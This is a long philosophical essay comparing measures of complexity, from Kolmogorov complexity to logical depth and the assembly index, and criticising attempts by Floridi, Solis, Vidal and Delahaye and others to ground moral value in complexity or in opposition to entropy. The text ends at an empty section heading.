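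"A million tosses of a fair coin" is a good and very short theory of the coin flips. Ay and colleagues prove that random strings of length n have an effective complexity of at most about log₂ n (20 bits here) plus a smaller term. The other three strings also score low because they all have short programs, and the effective complexity of a string x can never exceed K(x) + Δ. This limit holds because one possible theory of any x is that x was certain to occur.

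Strings with an effective complexity close to their length do exist, as Ay and colleagues also prove, but they are hard to come by. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, explain why for a close relative of effective complexity called sophistication. It replaces probability distributions with sets of strings:

soph_c(x) = min{K(S) : x ∈ S, and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c}.

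Here S is a set that contains x, |S| is the number of strings in it, and c is another allowance. A short program that makes random choices, such as a simulation of cream mixing into coffee, will almost never produce a sophisticated string, however intricate its output looks. This is because the set of its roughly equally likely outputs has a short description, and almost every output is a typical member of that set. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that sophistication in this form seems irrelevant to coffee cups and other physical systems.

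Sophistication can also drop sharply when c rises slightly, but adding c to the score and minimising the total fixes this. Neither measure is computable, and sophistication is hard even to approximate because we have to search for both the best set and the best way to pick x out of it. *Statistical complexity of software systems represented as multi-layer networks* (2025) rejects effective complexity as a measure of software because there is no accepted way to calculate it.

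Gell-Mann and Lloyd allowed users of effective complexity to restrict which theories count. In an example from Ay and colleagues, a scientist considers it important that the fine-structure constant, which governs the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137, and so accepts only theories that explain this value. Ruling out theories can raise the effective complexity of the universe but never lower it, so this scientist will tend to find a higher complexity than a colleague who treats the constant as an accident. This is awkward for a theory of value, because somebody has to decide what is important before measuring complexity.

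A similar decision arises with coarse-graining, which means describing a system by its larger features and ignoring finer detail. Dehghani (2025), in *Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure*, follows Lloyd and Pagels in arguing that any measure that separates regularity from randomness must start from a coarse-graining. A sand heap has few regularities to record if we describe it by its outline and average grain size, but millions if we decide that the position of every grain matters.

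Ay and colleagues proved that a string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must be astronomically deep. The converse is false, since the game answers are very deep but have low effective complexity, because a tiny program can count to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020) describes a scale that accounts for this by replacing a running time with the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before halting. On this scale, the depth of the game answers shrinks to a few dozen bits. Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proved that a version of depth on this scale agrees with the corrected version of sophistication to within about log n. Much of the difference between the two measures thus comes from how they count time.

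### Prediction, energy and assembly

James Crutchfield and Karl Young designed statistical complexity for processes that unfold over time. Two past histories belong to the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. If σ stands for a causal state and p(σ) for its probability, then

C = −Σ p(σ) log₂ p(σ).

Statistical complexity, C, is the average amount of memory that an ideal predictor needs. A fair coin has a single causal state, because past tosses don't help to predict the next one, so C is 0. A source of endless zeros also scores 0. The sequence 010101... has two states and scores 1 bit. An analyst who had only the strings and ordinary statistical methods would find nothing that helps to predict the digits of π or the game answers, and would score both at about 0.

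Researchers can calculate C for a known process with a manageable number of states, or estimate it from data. Dehghani warns that estimates from too little data tend to be too high, because the usual algorithms split one state into several. The software study above uses "statistical complexity" for a different measure, which combines the amount of information with the degree of organisation.

Eric Chaisson's measure, energy rate density, doesn't involve strings at all. For a system of mass m with power P flowing through it, the formula is

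Φ = P / m.

Chaisson wanted one quantity that could describe galaxies, planets, organisms and technological societies, and Φ has the advantage that anyone with the right instruments can measure it. The Sun produces about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a resting adult about 1.4. However, a two-kilowatt kettle that weighs two kilograms when full uses 1,000. Vidal and Delahaye object that Φ also doesn't capture computation, since a modern microprocessor can do a million times as many operations with the same energy as a computer from 40 years ago. A disk drive uses the same power, and so has the same Φ, whichever of the four test strings it holds.

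The assembly index comes from the search for the origins of life. It is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts, when any piece already made can be reused. For example, 01010101 takes three joins: 0 and 1 make 01, two copies of 01 make 0101, and two copies of 0101 make the whole string. *Metrology of Complexity and Implications for the Study of the Emergence* (2026) explains that the inventors designed the index around what a mass spectrometer can measure, so that chemists could test molecules in the laboratory. The index is computable in principle, because we could check every possible sequence of joins, but the number of sequences grows very quickly with the size of the object.

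Twenty-five joins are enough to build the zeros by repeated doubling. The coin flips, π and the game answers each need tens of thousands, because long blocks rarely repeat in them.

Critics say the index is nothing new. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) argues that it is equivalent to the Lempel–Ziv family of compression methods, which save space by storing a repeated block once and referring back to it. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy and Rendered Redundant* (2024) adds that Shannon entropy and a standard compressor do as well or better on the same data. Even if the critics are right, the index may still be useful to a chemist, who can measure it directly in a molecule. But a moral theorist should be concerned that, on strings, it ranks sequences of coin flips as the most complex, just as compressed file size does.

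### Which string comes first?

The approximate scores in the table follow from the definitions and illustrative program lengths given earlier, with b set to 10,000 bits for logical depth.

| Measure | Zeros | Coin flips | π | Game answers | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy, from proportions of 0s and 1s | 0 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | Tie of all but zeros |
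| Kolmogorov complexity | 50 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 5,000 bits | Coin flips |
| Logical depth | 10⁶ steps | 10⁶ steps | 4 × 10⁸ steps | 10³⁰¹ steps | Game answers |
| Effective complexity and sophistication | Very low | Very low | At most about 1,000 bits | At most about 5,000 bits | No clear leader |
| Statistical complexity, from data | 0 bits | 0 bits | About 0 bits | About 0 bits | Tie |
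| Energy rate density | Same | Same | Same | Same | Tie |
| Assembly index | 25 joins | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands | Tens of thousands | Near-tie of all but zeros |

Only logical depth ranks the game answers clearly above the coin flips, which helps explain why it attracts people who want a measure of organised complexity. This ranking assumes that nobody will find a short program that solves the game quickly. If someone did, we would have to conclude that the string of game answers had been shallow all along.

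### The coffee automaton

The physicist Sean Carroll asked why interesting structure appears midway through the history of the universe. Aaronson and colleagues, including Carroll, looked for the same pattern in a simulated cup of coffee. The simulation is a square grid that starts with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the "interacting" version, each step swaps one randomly chosen pair of adjacent cream and coffee particles. In the "non-interacting" version, every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction at each step, and any number of particles can share a cell.

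To estimate entropy, they compressed the full grid with gzip and recorded the file size. To estimate complexity, they replaced each cell with the average of the small square around it, sorted the averages into three groups (mostly coffee, mostly cream and mixed), and used the compressed file size of this blurred picture as the score. They considered sophistication and logical depth but knew no efficient way to approximate either. They also doubted that running time was the right thing to measure, since a simple, fast program can produce the swirling tendrils that most people would call complex.

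Estimated entropy rose in both versions as the liquids mixed. Complexity rose and then fell, as predicted. On larger grids, peak complexity grew in proportion to the length of a side, and maximum entropy in proportion to the area.

But part of this result was an artefact. When cream fades gradually into coffee, some row of the blurred picture lies on the border between two groups. Tiny random fluctuations then put its cells in one group or the other, and gzip has to record a meaningless jagged pattern. Aaronson and colleagues corrected for this by using seven groups instead of three, and by moving a cell to the most common group in its row if it was only one group away. After the correction, the curve for the interacting version still rose and fell, but the curve for the non-interacting version became low and flat.

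They also proved that the non-interacting version never becomes complex. If the blurred squares are large enough, the amount of cream in each is almost certain to stay close to its expected value, which depends only on the row and the time. A program given the grid's width n and the time t can calculate the whole blurred picture, apart from the small adjustments, so the picture's Kolmogorov complexity is at most log₂ n + log₂ t plus a constant. For a grid 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, that is about 20 bits plus the constant.

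The evidence for the interacting version was only numerical, and there is some reason to doubt it. Swapping two like neighbours would change nothing, so apart from timing the rule is the same as swapping neighbours at random. Each particle, taken individually, then moves at random, and the expected amount of cream again depends only on the row and the time. Unless the actual amounts differ greatly from the expected ones, the remaining rise and fall may be an artefact too. File sizes can't show whether it is, because they give only upper bounds on complexity.

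Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure matches human intuition partly because they based it on that intuition. But they argue that blurring neighbouring cells together is natural in physics, since particles interact with their neighbours and large features are easier to observe than small ones.

### Recent comparisons

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not produced agreement on the best measure. Dehghani classifies measures by whether they capture randomness, regularity or complexity, and stresses that randomness and regularity are not opposites, because a system can be unpredictable in detail and orderly overall. Kolmogorov complexity responds to both randomness and regularity. Dehghani lists logical depth, effective complexity and sophistication as capturing regularity and complexity but not randomness. Measures in this group can still give very different results. The game answers,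 for example, have extremely high logical depth but almost no sophistication.

Other researchers use several measures at once. *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (2026) gives three scores to each structure that builds itself from tiles: the smallest number of tile types, the smallest number of ways the tiles can stick together, and the compressed length of the assembly rules. All three scores may be too high, because the researchers could not always check every set of rules that builds a structure. Using three measures is reasonable for studying how structures form, but someone who has to decide which of two structures to save will need a way to combine the scores.

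Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, a measure that depends on how much computation an observer can do. The observer considers only models that run within a time limit and looks for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Epiplexity is the amount of information in that model, and the unpredicted remainder counts as random. To estimate it, they train a neural network on the data and add up how far its prediction error is above its final level at each step of training. The network can learn a lot from photographs of animals, but almost nothing from the same photographs with their pixels shuffled.

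The time limit changes what counts as structure. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, an observer with unlimited time can just run the rules. A limited observer does better by learning which moving shapes emerge and how they behave, so it ends up with a larger model. Aaronson and colleagues had suggested that limits on computation might rescue sophistication in a similar way. However, such limits also hide the structure in very deep strings. Working out the game answers takes 10³⁰¹ steps, far more than any physical observer could carry out, so the answers would look like coin flips to every such observer.

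## Is the good the opposite of entropy?

Some theorists start with what ruins things instead of measuring what makes them good. Fire, rot and war all turn organised things into disorganised ones, and physicists already have a measure of disorder, entropy. If disorder is the basic evil, perhaps order is the basic good, and nobody would need to choose between rival measures of complexity.

### Wiener and thermoethics

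In thermodynamics, the entropy of a system is

S = k log W,

where k is a constant and W is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same on a large scale. Ten gas molecules can all be in the left half of a box in only one way, but they can divide evenly between the two halves in 252 ways, so the even division has the higher entropy. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the universe never decreases. A refrigerator lowers the entropy of the food inside it only by raising the entropy of the kitchen by at least as much.

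The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described this process in moral language. In a 1954 passage quoted in *Complex-Information Ethics Theory* (Solis, 2022), he wrote that scientists play against "the arch enemy, disorganization", and asked whether this devil was Manichaean (an independent evil power) or Augustinian (a mere lack of order). He also called information a measure of order, just as entropy is a measure of disorder. Solis, a physician, thinks Wiener was perhaps the first to link information with the good and entropy with the bad. But in this passage Wiener describes what scientists struggle against, and does not argue that disorder is evil.

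Solis also makes a mathematical argument, but it fails. Solis gives the information in one of M equally likely messages as −k log₂ M, and infers from the minus sign that information is the opposite of entropy. If k is 1, a choice among eight messages would then carry −3 bits. It actually carries log₂ 8, or 3 bits, because the minus sign in Shannon's formula cancels the negative logarithms of the probabilities. Shannon's measure and physical entropy therefore both rise with the number of possibilities. We can still define information as the uncertainty that an observation removes, but by that definition the sand heap would again score higher than the book.

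Thermoethics is an attempt to base ethics on physical entropy. Vidal and Delahaye trace it to Wilhelm Ostwald in 1912 and Robert Freitas in 1979. They describe its central principle as making the most of free energy (the energy available to do work) and avoiding unnecessary waste, disorder and entropy. The qualifier "unnecessary" is essential because nobody can live without producing entropy. An adult at rest and a burning candle each give off roughly 100 watts of heat, so they add entropy to a room at about the same rate. We can't determine from entropy measurements whether the candle is a waste, because that depends on whether anyone is reading by it.

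Low entropy is also a poor sign of value. Putting a goldfish in the freezer lowers its entropy and kills it. Montévil (2021) argues in *Entropies and the Anthropocene crisis* that we need more than the physical concept of entropy to understand biological and social organisation, which has a history and depends on how whole systems work.

### Floridi's information ethics

The philosopher Luciano Floridi developed a much more detailed theory, but he changed the meaning of "entropy". Floridi (1999), in *Information ethics*, set out to give a philosophical foundation to computer ethics, which deals with problems such as hacking and privacy. He argued that we can describe anything as an information object, a package of data about what it is and how it behaves. He calls the totality of these objects, with their processes, properties and relations, the "infosphere". It includes stones, stars and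 databases as well as people, and even our ancestors and future generations. He proposed four principles:

- We ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere.
- We ought to prevent entropy in the infosphere.
- We ought to remove entropy from the infosphere.
- We ought to promote the flourishing of information objects and of the whole infosphere.

The principles are in order of increasing moral value, and breaking an earlier one is more blameworthy than breaking a later one. Someone who causes entropy is therefore worse than someone who merely fails to enrich the infosphere. An action is good without qualification only if it causes no entropy. Floridi accepts that most actions we call good cause some entropy, and that we approve of them because they leave the infosphere better on balance.

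In *Information Ethics, Its Nature and Scope* (2006), Floridi uses "entropy" to mean any destruction, corruption, pollution or depletion of information objects or, in metaphysical terms, any impoverishment of being. He writes that this is "most emphatically not" the physicist's quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts him on this point with Wiener, who uses the term in the physicist's sense. One of Floridi's examples is the torture of an innocent child, which increases entropy in his sense and which nothing that happens later can redeem. An hour of torture may well produce less physical entropy than an hour of jogging.

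Physics doesn't determine what counts as an impoverishment, so Floridi needs another standard. He drew up a tentative list of 27 properties that help the infosphere flourish, and paired most of them with a kind of entropy. He set accuracy against inaccuracy, for example, and order against disorder. But he counts both disclosure and secrecy as entropy, because disclosure ends confidentiality and secrecy prevents dissemination. A hospital that publishes a patient's records therefore causes one kind of entropy and removes another. Most people would say that the hospital did wrong, but they would be relying on their views about privacy rather than on entropy.

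Floridi and Sanders (1999), in *Entropy-based Information Ethics*, met the same problem when they tried to formally define entropy in cyberspace. A person who reads an email may be a legitimate recipient in one situation and an eavesdropper in another, so the definition had to vary with the situation. They conceded that without a prior view of good and bad structure, the notion of entropy is "in danger of becoming circular". They therefore wrote down such a view mathematically, as an "entropy structure", and defined evil actions as those that increase entropy relative to it. This makes the view explicit, so others can check whether it is applied consistently, but whoever writes down the entropy structure must already have decided what is good.

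### Does entropy depend on the description?

The computer scientist Hector Zenil thinks that information ethics rests on a misunderstanding of entropy. In *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches* (2018), he objects that we can't minimise entropy until we choose a feature to measure, and that the choice is arbitrary. Suppose a shelf holds 32 different novels, all bound in red. If someone picks a book at random, the Shannon entropy of its colour is 0 bits and that of its title is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. Someone minimising the entropy of colours should therefore leave the shelf alone, while someone minimising the entropy of titles should replace the collection with 32 copies of one novel. Zenil also objects that minimising entropy can lead to triviality, as it does here.

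The complaint about triviality is decisive against anyone who wants to minimise Shannon entropy, but Floridi doesn't want to do that. He counts the loss of pattern and differentiation as entropy, and he wants the infosphere to gain variety, so he would say that the 32 identical copies make it poorer. He also denies that his theory requires a "ridiculous struggle against thermodynamics".

Zenil's point about features still applies, because Floridi holds that we always describe things at some "level of abstraction", a chosen set of features. He imagines three people discussing what may be a car. A collector mentions that it has had only one owner, a mechanic notices that the engine isn't the original, and an economist says that the old engine used too much fuel. Replacing the engine might be a loss of authenticity to the collector and an improvement to the economist. We have to decide which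 features matter before we can say whether the replacement caused entropy in Floridi's sense.

### Why should being an information object matter?

Floridi claims that every information object has some intrinsic value and deserves at least minimal respect, though other considerations can override it. His main argument concerns Mary, a child born brain-dead. Most people believe that her body deserves respect, yet she can't reason or feel and isn't alive, so theories that base moral worth on reason, sensation or life can't explain the belief. Floridi concludes that her body deserves respect because it is an information object.

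In *There's something about Mary*, Himma (2004) replies that a rock is just as much an information object as Mary's body, so being one can't be why the body deserves more respect. Floridi ranks people and other responsible agents highest among information objects because they can understand the infosphere and deliberately improve it, but Mary's body can't do this any more than the rock can. If he also appeals to life or sentience, his opponents can do the same without granting any respect to rocks. They might say that we respect the bodies of those who were persons or would normally have become persons. Himma adds that if respecting Mary's body committed us to respecting nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage, it would be reasonable to respect none of them.

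Himma also finds no widely shared belief from which Floridi's conclusion would follow. Arguments for the moral standing of animals start from the belief that cruelty is wrong. The nearest equivalent for information is that people seek knowledge for its own sake, but this shows at most that it is good for people to have knowledge, not that we owe anything to knowledge itself. We also value happiness for its own sake, but our duties are to people rather than to happiness. Someone who bases moral value on complexity can likewise claim that a world with more complexity is better without claiming that we owe anything to a complex thing such as a hurricane.

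Himma also objects that nobody could break Floridi's principles. If an information object is a set of statements describing a thing, then it is abstract, like the number 2, and burning down a library does not destroy the statements that describe it. In his later article, Floridi writes that entropy is the destruction of informational objects and not of information, so he may mean the library itself, considered as something we can describe in terms of information. People can destroy that. But if an information object is only a thing that we can describe in this way, calling it one gives us no new reason to respect it.

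Doyle (2010), in *A critique of information ethics*, argues that Floridi fails to show why the moral community should extend beyond beings that can suffer or have preferences. Floridi had already tried to shift the burden of proof by arguing that any attempt to exclude non-living things rests on an arbitrary choice of features, and that since we are fallible it may be better to include too much than too little. But the capacity to suffer is not an arbitrary place to draw the line. Himma quotes Peter Singer's remark that kicking a stone along the road makes no difference to its welfare, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked.

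Doyle also finds the practical implications of information ethics mostly unclear. Floridi says the theory provides a foundation for solving problems and doesn't solve them directly. He compares it to environmental ethics, which accepts culling and does not oblige us to feed wild carnivores a vegetarian diet. But he also says his theory has no bias in principle against abortion, human cloning or animal experiments, and is definitely opposed only to ignorance of their consequences, a position that people on either side of those debates could accept.

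### Solis and the "net positive" clause

If everything has some value because it contains information, a theory needs to explain why some things have much more value than others. *The value added of organized information* (2015) proposes distinguishing levels of organised information, such as matter, life, minds, society and culture. Solis goes further and reserves intrinsic value for complex systems. The directive of Solis's complex-information ethics is to perpetuate and enhance "net positive deep informational artifacts and processes".

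Solis calls a system "deep" when it has many layers of relationships, as when atoms form molecules, molecules form cells, and cells form animals that live in ecosystems. This is different from logical depth. Solis considers every numerical measure of complexity flawed and uses a checklist instead. A complex system has many interacting parts with no central control, needs a flow of energy, and is neither too ordered nor too random. It also organises itself and behaves in ways we would not predict from its parts, and most authorities add that it must adapt. A rainforest and a stock market qualify, but a symphony, a novel and a microprocessor do not. Solis gives those only instrumental value, which comes from their meaning or rarity. The last copy of a book would therefore have no value apart from what it offers to people or other agents.

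Solis argues that complex systems have intrinsic value because without them there would be no moral agents and hence no ethics. But being necessary for something else gives a thing instrumental value, not intrinsic value. We need the Sun too, yet Solis says it isn't an object of moral concern, since we can't significantly affect it. If engineers learned to dim the Sun, we would urgently need to stop them, but this would not show that the Sun was valuable for its own sake.

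Solis includes the words "net positive" to avoid preserving everything complex. A system may fail the test if it intentionally or needlessly harms other deep systems or artefacts, or if it substantially harms something more complex than itself. Solis's examples include smallpox, malaria and the plague bacterium, which nobody could recreate with foreseeable technology but which cause higher organisms so much misery that their loss would be no cause for regret.

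As Solis states it, this restriction relies partly on standards other than complexity. We could avoid those standards by defining harm as a loss of complexity and calling a system net positive if it adds more complexity than it destroys. This version would probably condemn smallpox, which kills people, but it would favour head lice. Lice are complex living things, and a child who has them itches without becoming any less complex. When Solis mentions misery, suffering seems to count in its own right. Solis could reply that suffering is a loss of order, since the theory classes it with disease and death as a failure of a complex system's key relationships. But pain is often a sign that the nerves are working properly. A general anaesthetic temporarily simplifies a patient's brain activity, and the patient is much better off for it during surgery.

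The word "needlessly" also brings in a separate standard. Solis asks whether we should save a rare, obscure plant at the expense of farmland. If farmers plough up the last place where it grows, whether they harm it needlessly depends on how hungry their families are and how much a family's hunger matters. Comparing greater and lesser complexities also requires ranking them, and Solis holds that no existing measure is reliable enough to do that. Solis leaves a full method for weighing these goods to later work.

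### Should we save free energy or use it faster?

People who agree about the physics can still draw opposite conclusions about what to do. Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is a movement to speed up the development of technology and artificial intelligence. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) claim that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into more entropy. They attribute life, evolution and intelligence to this tendency, and treat capitalism as a form of intelligence. They want to help accelerate the process, which they describe as following the "will of the universe".

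However, they do not call entropy good. When they describe the movement's goals, they write of converting free energy into "utility", and they want to preserve life and intelligence by finding resources beyond the solar system. Thermoethicists also want to make good use of free energy, so the disagreement is mainly about pace. Suppose a country could burn its gas reserves within 30 years to grow quickly, or use them sparingly for 300. A thermoethicist would be inclined to choose the slower plan if it wasted less. An accelerationist might choose the faster one in the hope that growth would open up new sources of energy. Total entropy would rise under both plans, so the second law is no basis for choosing between them.

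It also doesn't follow that we should promote whatever the universe tends towards. A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. Even if the doctor is right about the nitrogen cycle, that is no reason to let her die. Similarly, a wildfire can release in an afternoon the free energy that a forest took decades to store. To explain why that is bad, a thermoethicist has to say why the heat is a waste, and an accelerationist has to say why it doesn't count as utility.

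## Can logical depth measure moral value?

Vidal and Delahaye have the most developed theory that bases moral value on complexity. They set thermoethics aside and start from computation, identifying organized complexity with logical depth, roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. They have to explain why needing a long computation to produce should make a thing good, and show that the things we want to protect are logically deep.

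### Requirements and reasons

Vidal and Delahaye want their universal ethics to apply even in virtual worlds. It should justify the values that all societies share and explain why people share them. These values include condemning murder, theft and lying, and approving of health, friendship and freedom. The ethics should assign value to books and museums as well as to people. It should also support extending moral concern from the family to the nation, to humanity, to other living things and even to the Earth's climate, and give guidance about cyborgs, machines and extraterrestrials.

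Their case against energy-based measures relies mostly on intuitions about which things are complex. Besides Chaisson's measure, they consider "emergy", the amount of solar energy used to make a thing. An aluminium ingot takes a great deal of energy to produce but is a simple object. Intricate patterns can also grow in a simulation like the Game of Life, where energy plays no role, and playing a symphony louder doesn't make it more complex. They reject Kolmogorov complexity because biologists who say that complexity has grown during evolution don't mean that randomness has.

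They choose depth for two reasons. First, its definition refers to the shortest program, so it reflects Occam's razor, the scientific preference for the simplest theory that explains the data. Second, they hold that an object has more value the longer it took to appear (if there was no simpler way to obtain it) and the harder it would be to rebuild. Occam's razor is a good reason to treat a short program as a plausible account of how an object arose, but it doesn't show that the object is valuable, since it applies equally to explanations of a tumour. The moral argument therefore depends on the difficulty of rebuilding.

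Vidal and Delahaye became more confident about logical depth between drafts. In the abstract of their first preprint, they call it "certainly a first approximation" of what they want. In the abstracts of the second preprint and the published chapter, they call it "a satisfactory notion". They didn't change the definition, and in the main text of the second preprint they still say that depth is suitable "at least in a first approximation".

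### Things that are hard to replace

Vidal and Delahaye cite a May 2014 talk by Bennett for the link between value and the difficulty of rebuilding. According to the Simons Foundation's *Symposium* (2014), a report on the meeting, Bennett asked which of the growing mass of scientific evidence is worth keeping, and answered that it is information with complexity and logical depth. He said that an object can display complexity if it "would be hard to replace" if it were destroyed, like the last copy of Shakespeare's plays but unlike a blank book.

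Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, had already asked whether mathematics could provide a less human-centred definition of good. He suggested that a good deed is one that increases the universe's complexity by building something hard to replace. He liked that this gives value to literature, genomes, ecosystems and even complex thoughts and emotions, viewed as patterns of atoms in people's brains. But he saw that a nuclear weapon is complex without being good. He tentatively proposed averaging over the consequences, since the bombing of Hiroshima irrecoverably destroyed private thoughts, relationships and artefacts. He concluded that an ethics based on mathematics is possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people.

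However, a thing can be hard to replace without being deep. The only record of a million coin flips is shallow, but if someone deletes it, nobody will ever recover it, because a guess has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of being right. The answers to the very hard board game are extremely deep, but anyone with the rules and enough computing time could work them out again exactly. Depth doesn't measure how hard it is to recover a lost description.

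Bennett could reply that a million new coin flips would be just as good as the old ones. That is usually true, but not for someone who had used the old ones as the key to an encrypted diary. We can't tell whether a replacement is just as good until we know what mattered about the original, which we can't learn from its depth.

One of Vidal and Delahaye's own examples has a similar problem. Nineteenth-century mathematicians had good reason to compile and store large tables of prime numbers. Computers can now generate primes so quickly that Vidal and Delahaye think it is better to delete such tables. Yet they also list the string of prime numbers as an example of great depth, and its depth is a mathematical property that faster computers don't change. Their recommendation relies instead on how easily the tables can be replaced in practice.

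### Preserve, augment and promote

The theory has three imperatives: to preserve organized complexity, to augment it, and to recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it.

People already follow the first imperative when they protect endangered species, restore monuments and back up their files. Vidal and Delahaye add that knowledge with no present use may become useful later, as non-Euclidean geometry did in the theory of relativity. This is a good reason to keep such knowledge, but it depends on what the knowledge leads to rather than its intrinsic value. Vidal and Delahaye also accept that losing an old structure is less serious if something else performs its function, which is why nobody misses vacuum-tube computers. But depth is a property of a structure, and a laptop that does the same calculations as a vacuum-tube computer doesn't preserve the older machine's structure. If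 preserving the function is enough, we also need to know which functions are worth preserving.

The second imperative, to augment organized complexity, takes time to carry out because, by Bennett's slow growth law, new complexity has to build on old. Following it also means deciding how to distribute complexity among people, countries or planets. Vidal and Delahaye describe five possible goals but don't choose one.

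They illustrate the third imperative with a mathematician who proves a theorem. Writing a book about the theorem helps preserve it, founding a library helps preserve the book, and supporting a government that raises taxes for libraries helps preserve the library. The library's security system isn't very complex, but it is valuable because it protects the books. Energy and a stable climate are valuable for similar reasons.

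Vidal and Delahaye use all three imperatives to compare a dictatorship with an equally complex democracy. They ask which would preserve and create more complexity in future, and think democracies are more favourable to diversity, art and science. But they accept that if totalitarian societies did better, we should prefer them. Their support for democracy therefore depends on a forecast. If a historian found that some tyranny had produced more great cathedrals and mathematics than its freer neighbours, that would be evidence in the tyranny's favour.

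### Long histories and shallow objects

Vidal and Delahaye conclude that organized complexity measures "the history of non-trivial steps that have occurred to produce an object". But logical depth depends only on the object's present state, so it doesn't measure that history. It concerns the most plausible way for that state to arise from a short description.

Bennett's blog post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) describes a system that can have a very long history and still be shallow. A row of black and white cells starts as a regular pattern with one small flaw and changes by a simple rule. The flaw spreads into an intricate wake, and for a while the row gets deeper as it ages. But if it keeps running for an immense time after reaching equilibrium, it becomes shallow again.

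Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, explains why. A program could reproduce the final state by simulating the row's entire history, but it would have to specify the number of steps. Suppose the row has a million cells. After a long enough time, the number of steps could be anything up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and most numbers of that size take about a million bits to write down. A program that contains the final state is no longer than the simulating program, and it finishes in about a million steps. The depth is therefore only about a million, even though the history may have lasted 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. A gas sealed in a box for long enough also has a long history and almost no depth.

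Bennett points out that the reverse can also happen, since something that seems to have had a long history might be the result of an extraordinarily unlikely fluctuation. If drifting atoms happened to form a perfect copy of the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, the copy would be exactly as deep as the original, though nobody had built it. Depth can measure value only if the copy would also be as valuable as the original, which would mean that the builders' work isn't what makes the Alhambra valuable.

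Vidal and Delahaye qualify their appeal to work by saying that a long process counts only if there was no simpler way to get the result, and that the effort behind a scientific theory must be "well-informed". A telephone directory therefore gains no extra value if somebody spends forty years copying it by hand. But the more they qualify the appeal to work, the closer they come to saying that only depth matters, and the less they can rely on our respect for the labour that went into a thing.

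Vidal and Delahaye also consider minimalist art. A painter might take years to arrive at a plain white canvas, but an image of it has about as little logical depth as a string of a million zeros. They reply that the computational content may lie in the new relations the work establishes with the world, and that we value such a work for the subtlety of what it implies. Nozick defended Picasso's line drawings in a similar way.

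To test this reply, we would have to measure the canvas together with its surroundings, including other paintings, critics and the history of art. These surroundings would be very deep without the canvas, and a painter's decision to exhibit a blank one might add little. An identical canvas in an art shop also has relations to the world, so we have to decide which relations count. Vidal and Delahaye say elsewhere that the market price of minimalist art depends on things like rarity and taste, and needn't match its ethical value. A defender could therefore find hidden depth in any blank canvas that deserves admiration and attribute the prices of the others to fashion. Until we have a rule for choosing the relations, such examples can't count for or against the theory.

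### When does an object's history begin?

Vidal and Delahaye ask whether a human being's history starts at birth, at the parents' birth, at the origin of life or at the origin of the universe. They correctly reply that this difficulty is not specific to their theory, because anyone who uses emergy must also decide how far back to count the sunlight, but they don't say where to start.

Under the formal definition, an object's logical depth includes everything needed to explain it, however long ago it happened, because the computation begins on a universal machine with only a short program. This makes very ordinary things deep. In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett describes a pull-tab from a beer can that he found outside his hotel. He calls it a "trivial and worthless byproduct of biological evolution", but it would be so implausible without such an evolution that it probably made the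 ground nearly as deep as the civilization that produced the beer. When an audience member asked him to compare it with the Alhambra, he said that the Alhambra was deeper, "but maybe not much". If value were proportional to depth, the pull-tab might be worth nearly as much as the Alhambra.

Bennett's blog post also defines relative depth, which could help. An object y is deep relative to x if every nearly shortest program for computing y from x is slow. If x describes a world that already has breweries and can factories, the pull-tab is shallow, because a program can quickly copy its design from x. A palace unlike any other building might still be deep. However, the result depends on the choice of x. If x described the Earth before life, the pull-tab would be deep again. Vidal and Delahaye don't discuss relative depth, and if they adopted it, they would need a reason for choosing one x over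 another.

### Does Bitcoin mining create value?

Vidal and Delahaye consider Bitcoin a favourable example. Its public record of transactions, the blockchain, grows when computers called miners add a new block. To add a block, a miner must find a number that gives a sufficiently small result when a scrambling function combines it with the block. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find one is trial and error.

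Suppose that each block takes about 2⁷⁰ attempts, and that the record has 100,000 blocks. A program that reproduces the record can either repeat the search for a block or contain the answer, which makes the program about 70 bits longer. If we allow 10,000 extra bits, the program can skip only about 140 of the searches. The record then has a depth of roughly

100,000 × 2⁷⁰ ≈ 10²⁶

steps, unless somebody finds a shortcut. The same searches protect the record, since anyone who altered an old transaction would have to repeat them for that block and every later one. Vidal and Delahaye say that depth makes the record nearly impossible to falsify, and they treat this as a concrete link between logical depth and intrinsic value.

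Zenil objects that Bitcoin mining artificially increases the depth of the world "without any evident benefit" while using up electricity and natural resources. The lack of benefit is debatable, because Bitcoin's users benefit from a record that is hard to forge. But that gives the depth instrumental value, as a way of protecting the transactions recorded. If miners did just as much searching to produce a record with no transactions in it, that record would be about as deep as the real one, but nobody would have a reason to want it.

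Vidal and Delahaye could answer that mining wastes energy that people might use to build other kinds of organized complexity. They already say that energy is valuable because it can be used this way. But miners use chips designed to perform as many steps as possible per unit of electricity, so it is hard to think of a use that would add more depth. Someone who thinks the electricity would be better used to light a library probably cares about something other than depth.

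### Attempts to estimate depth

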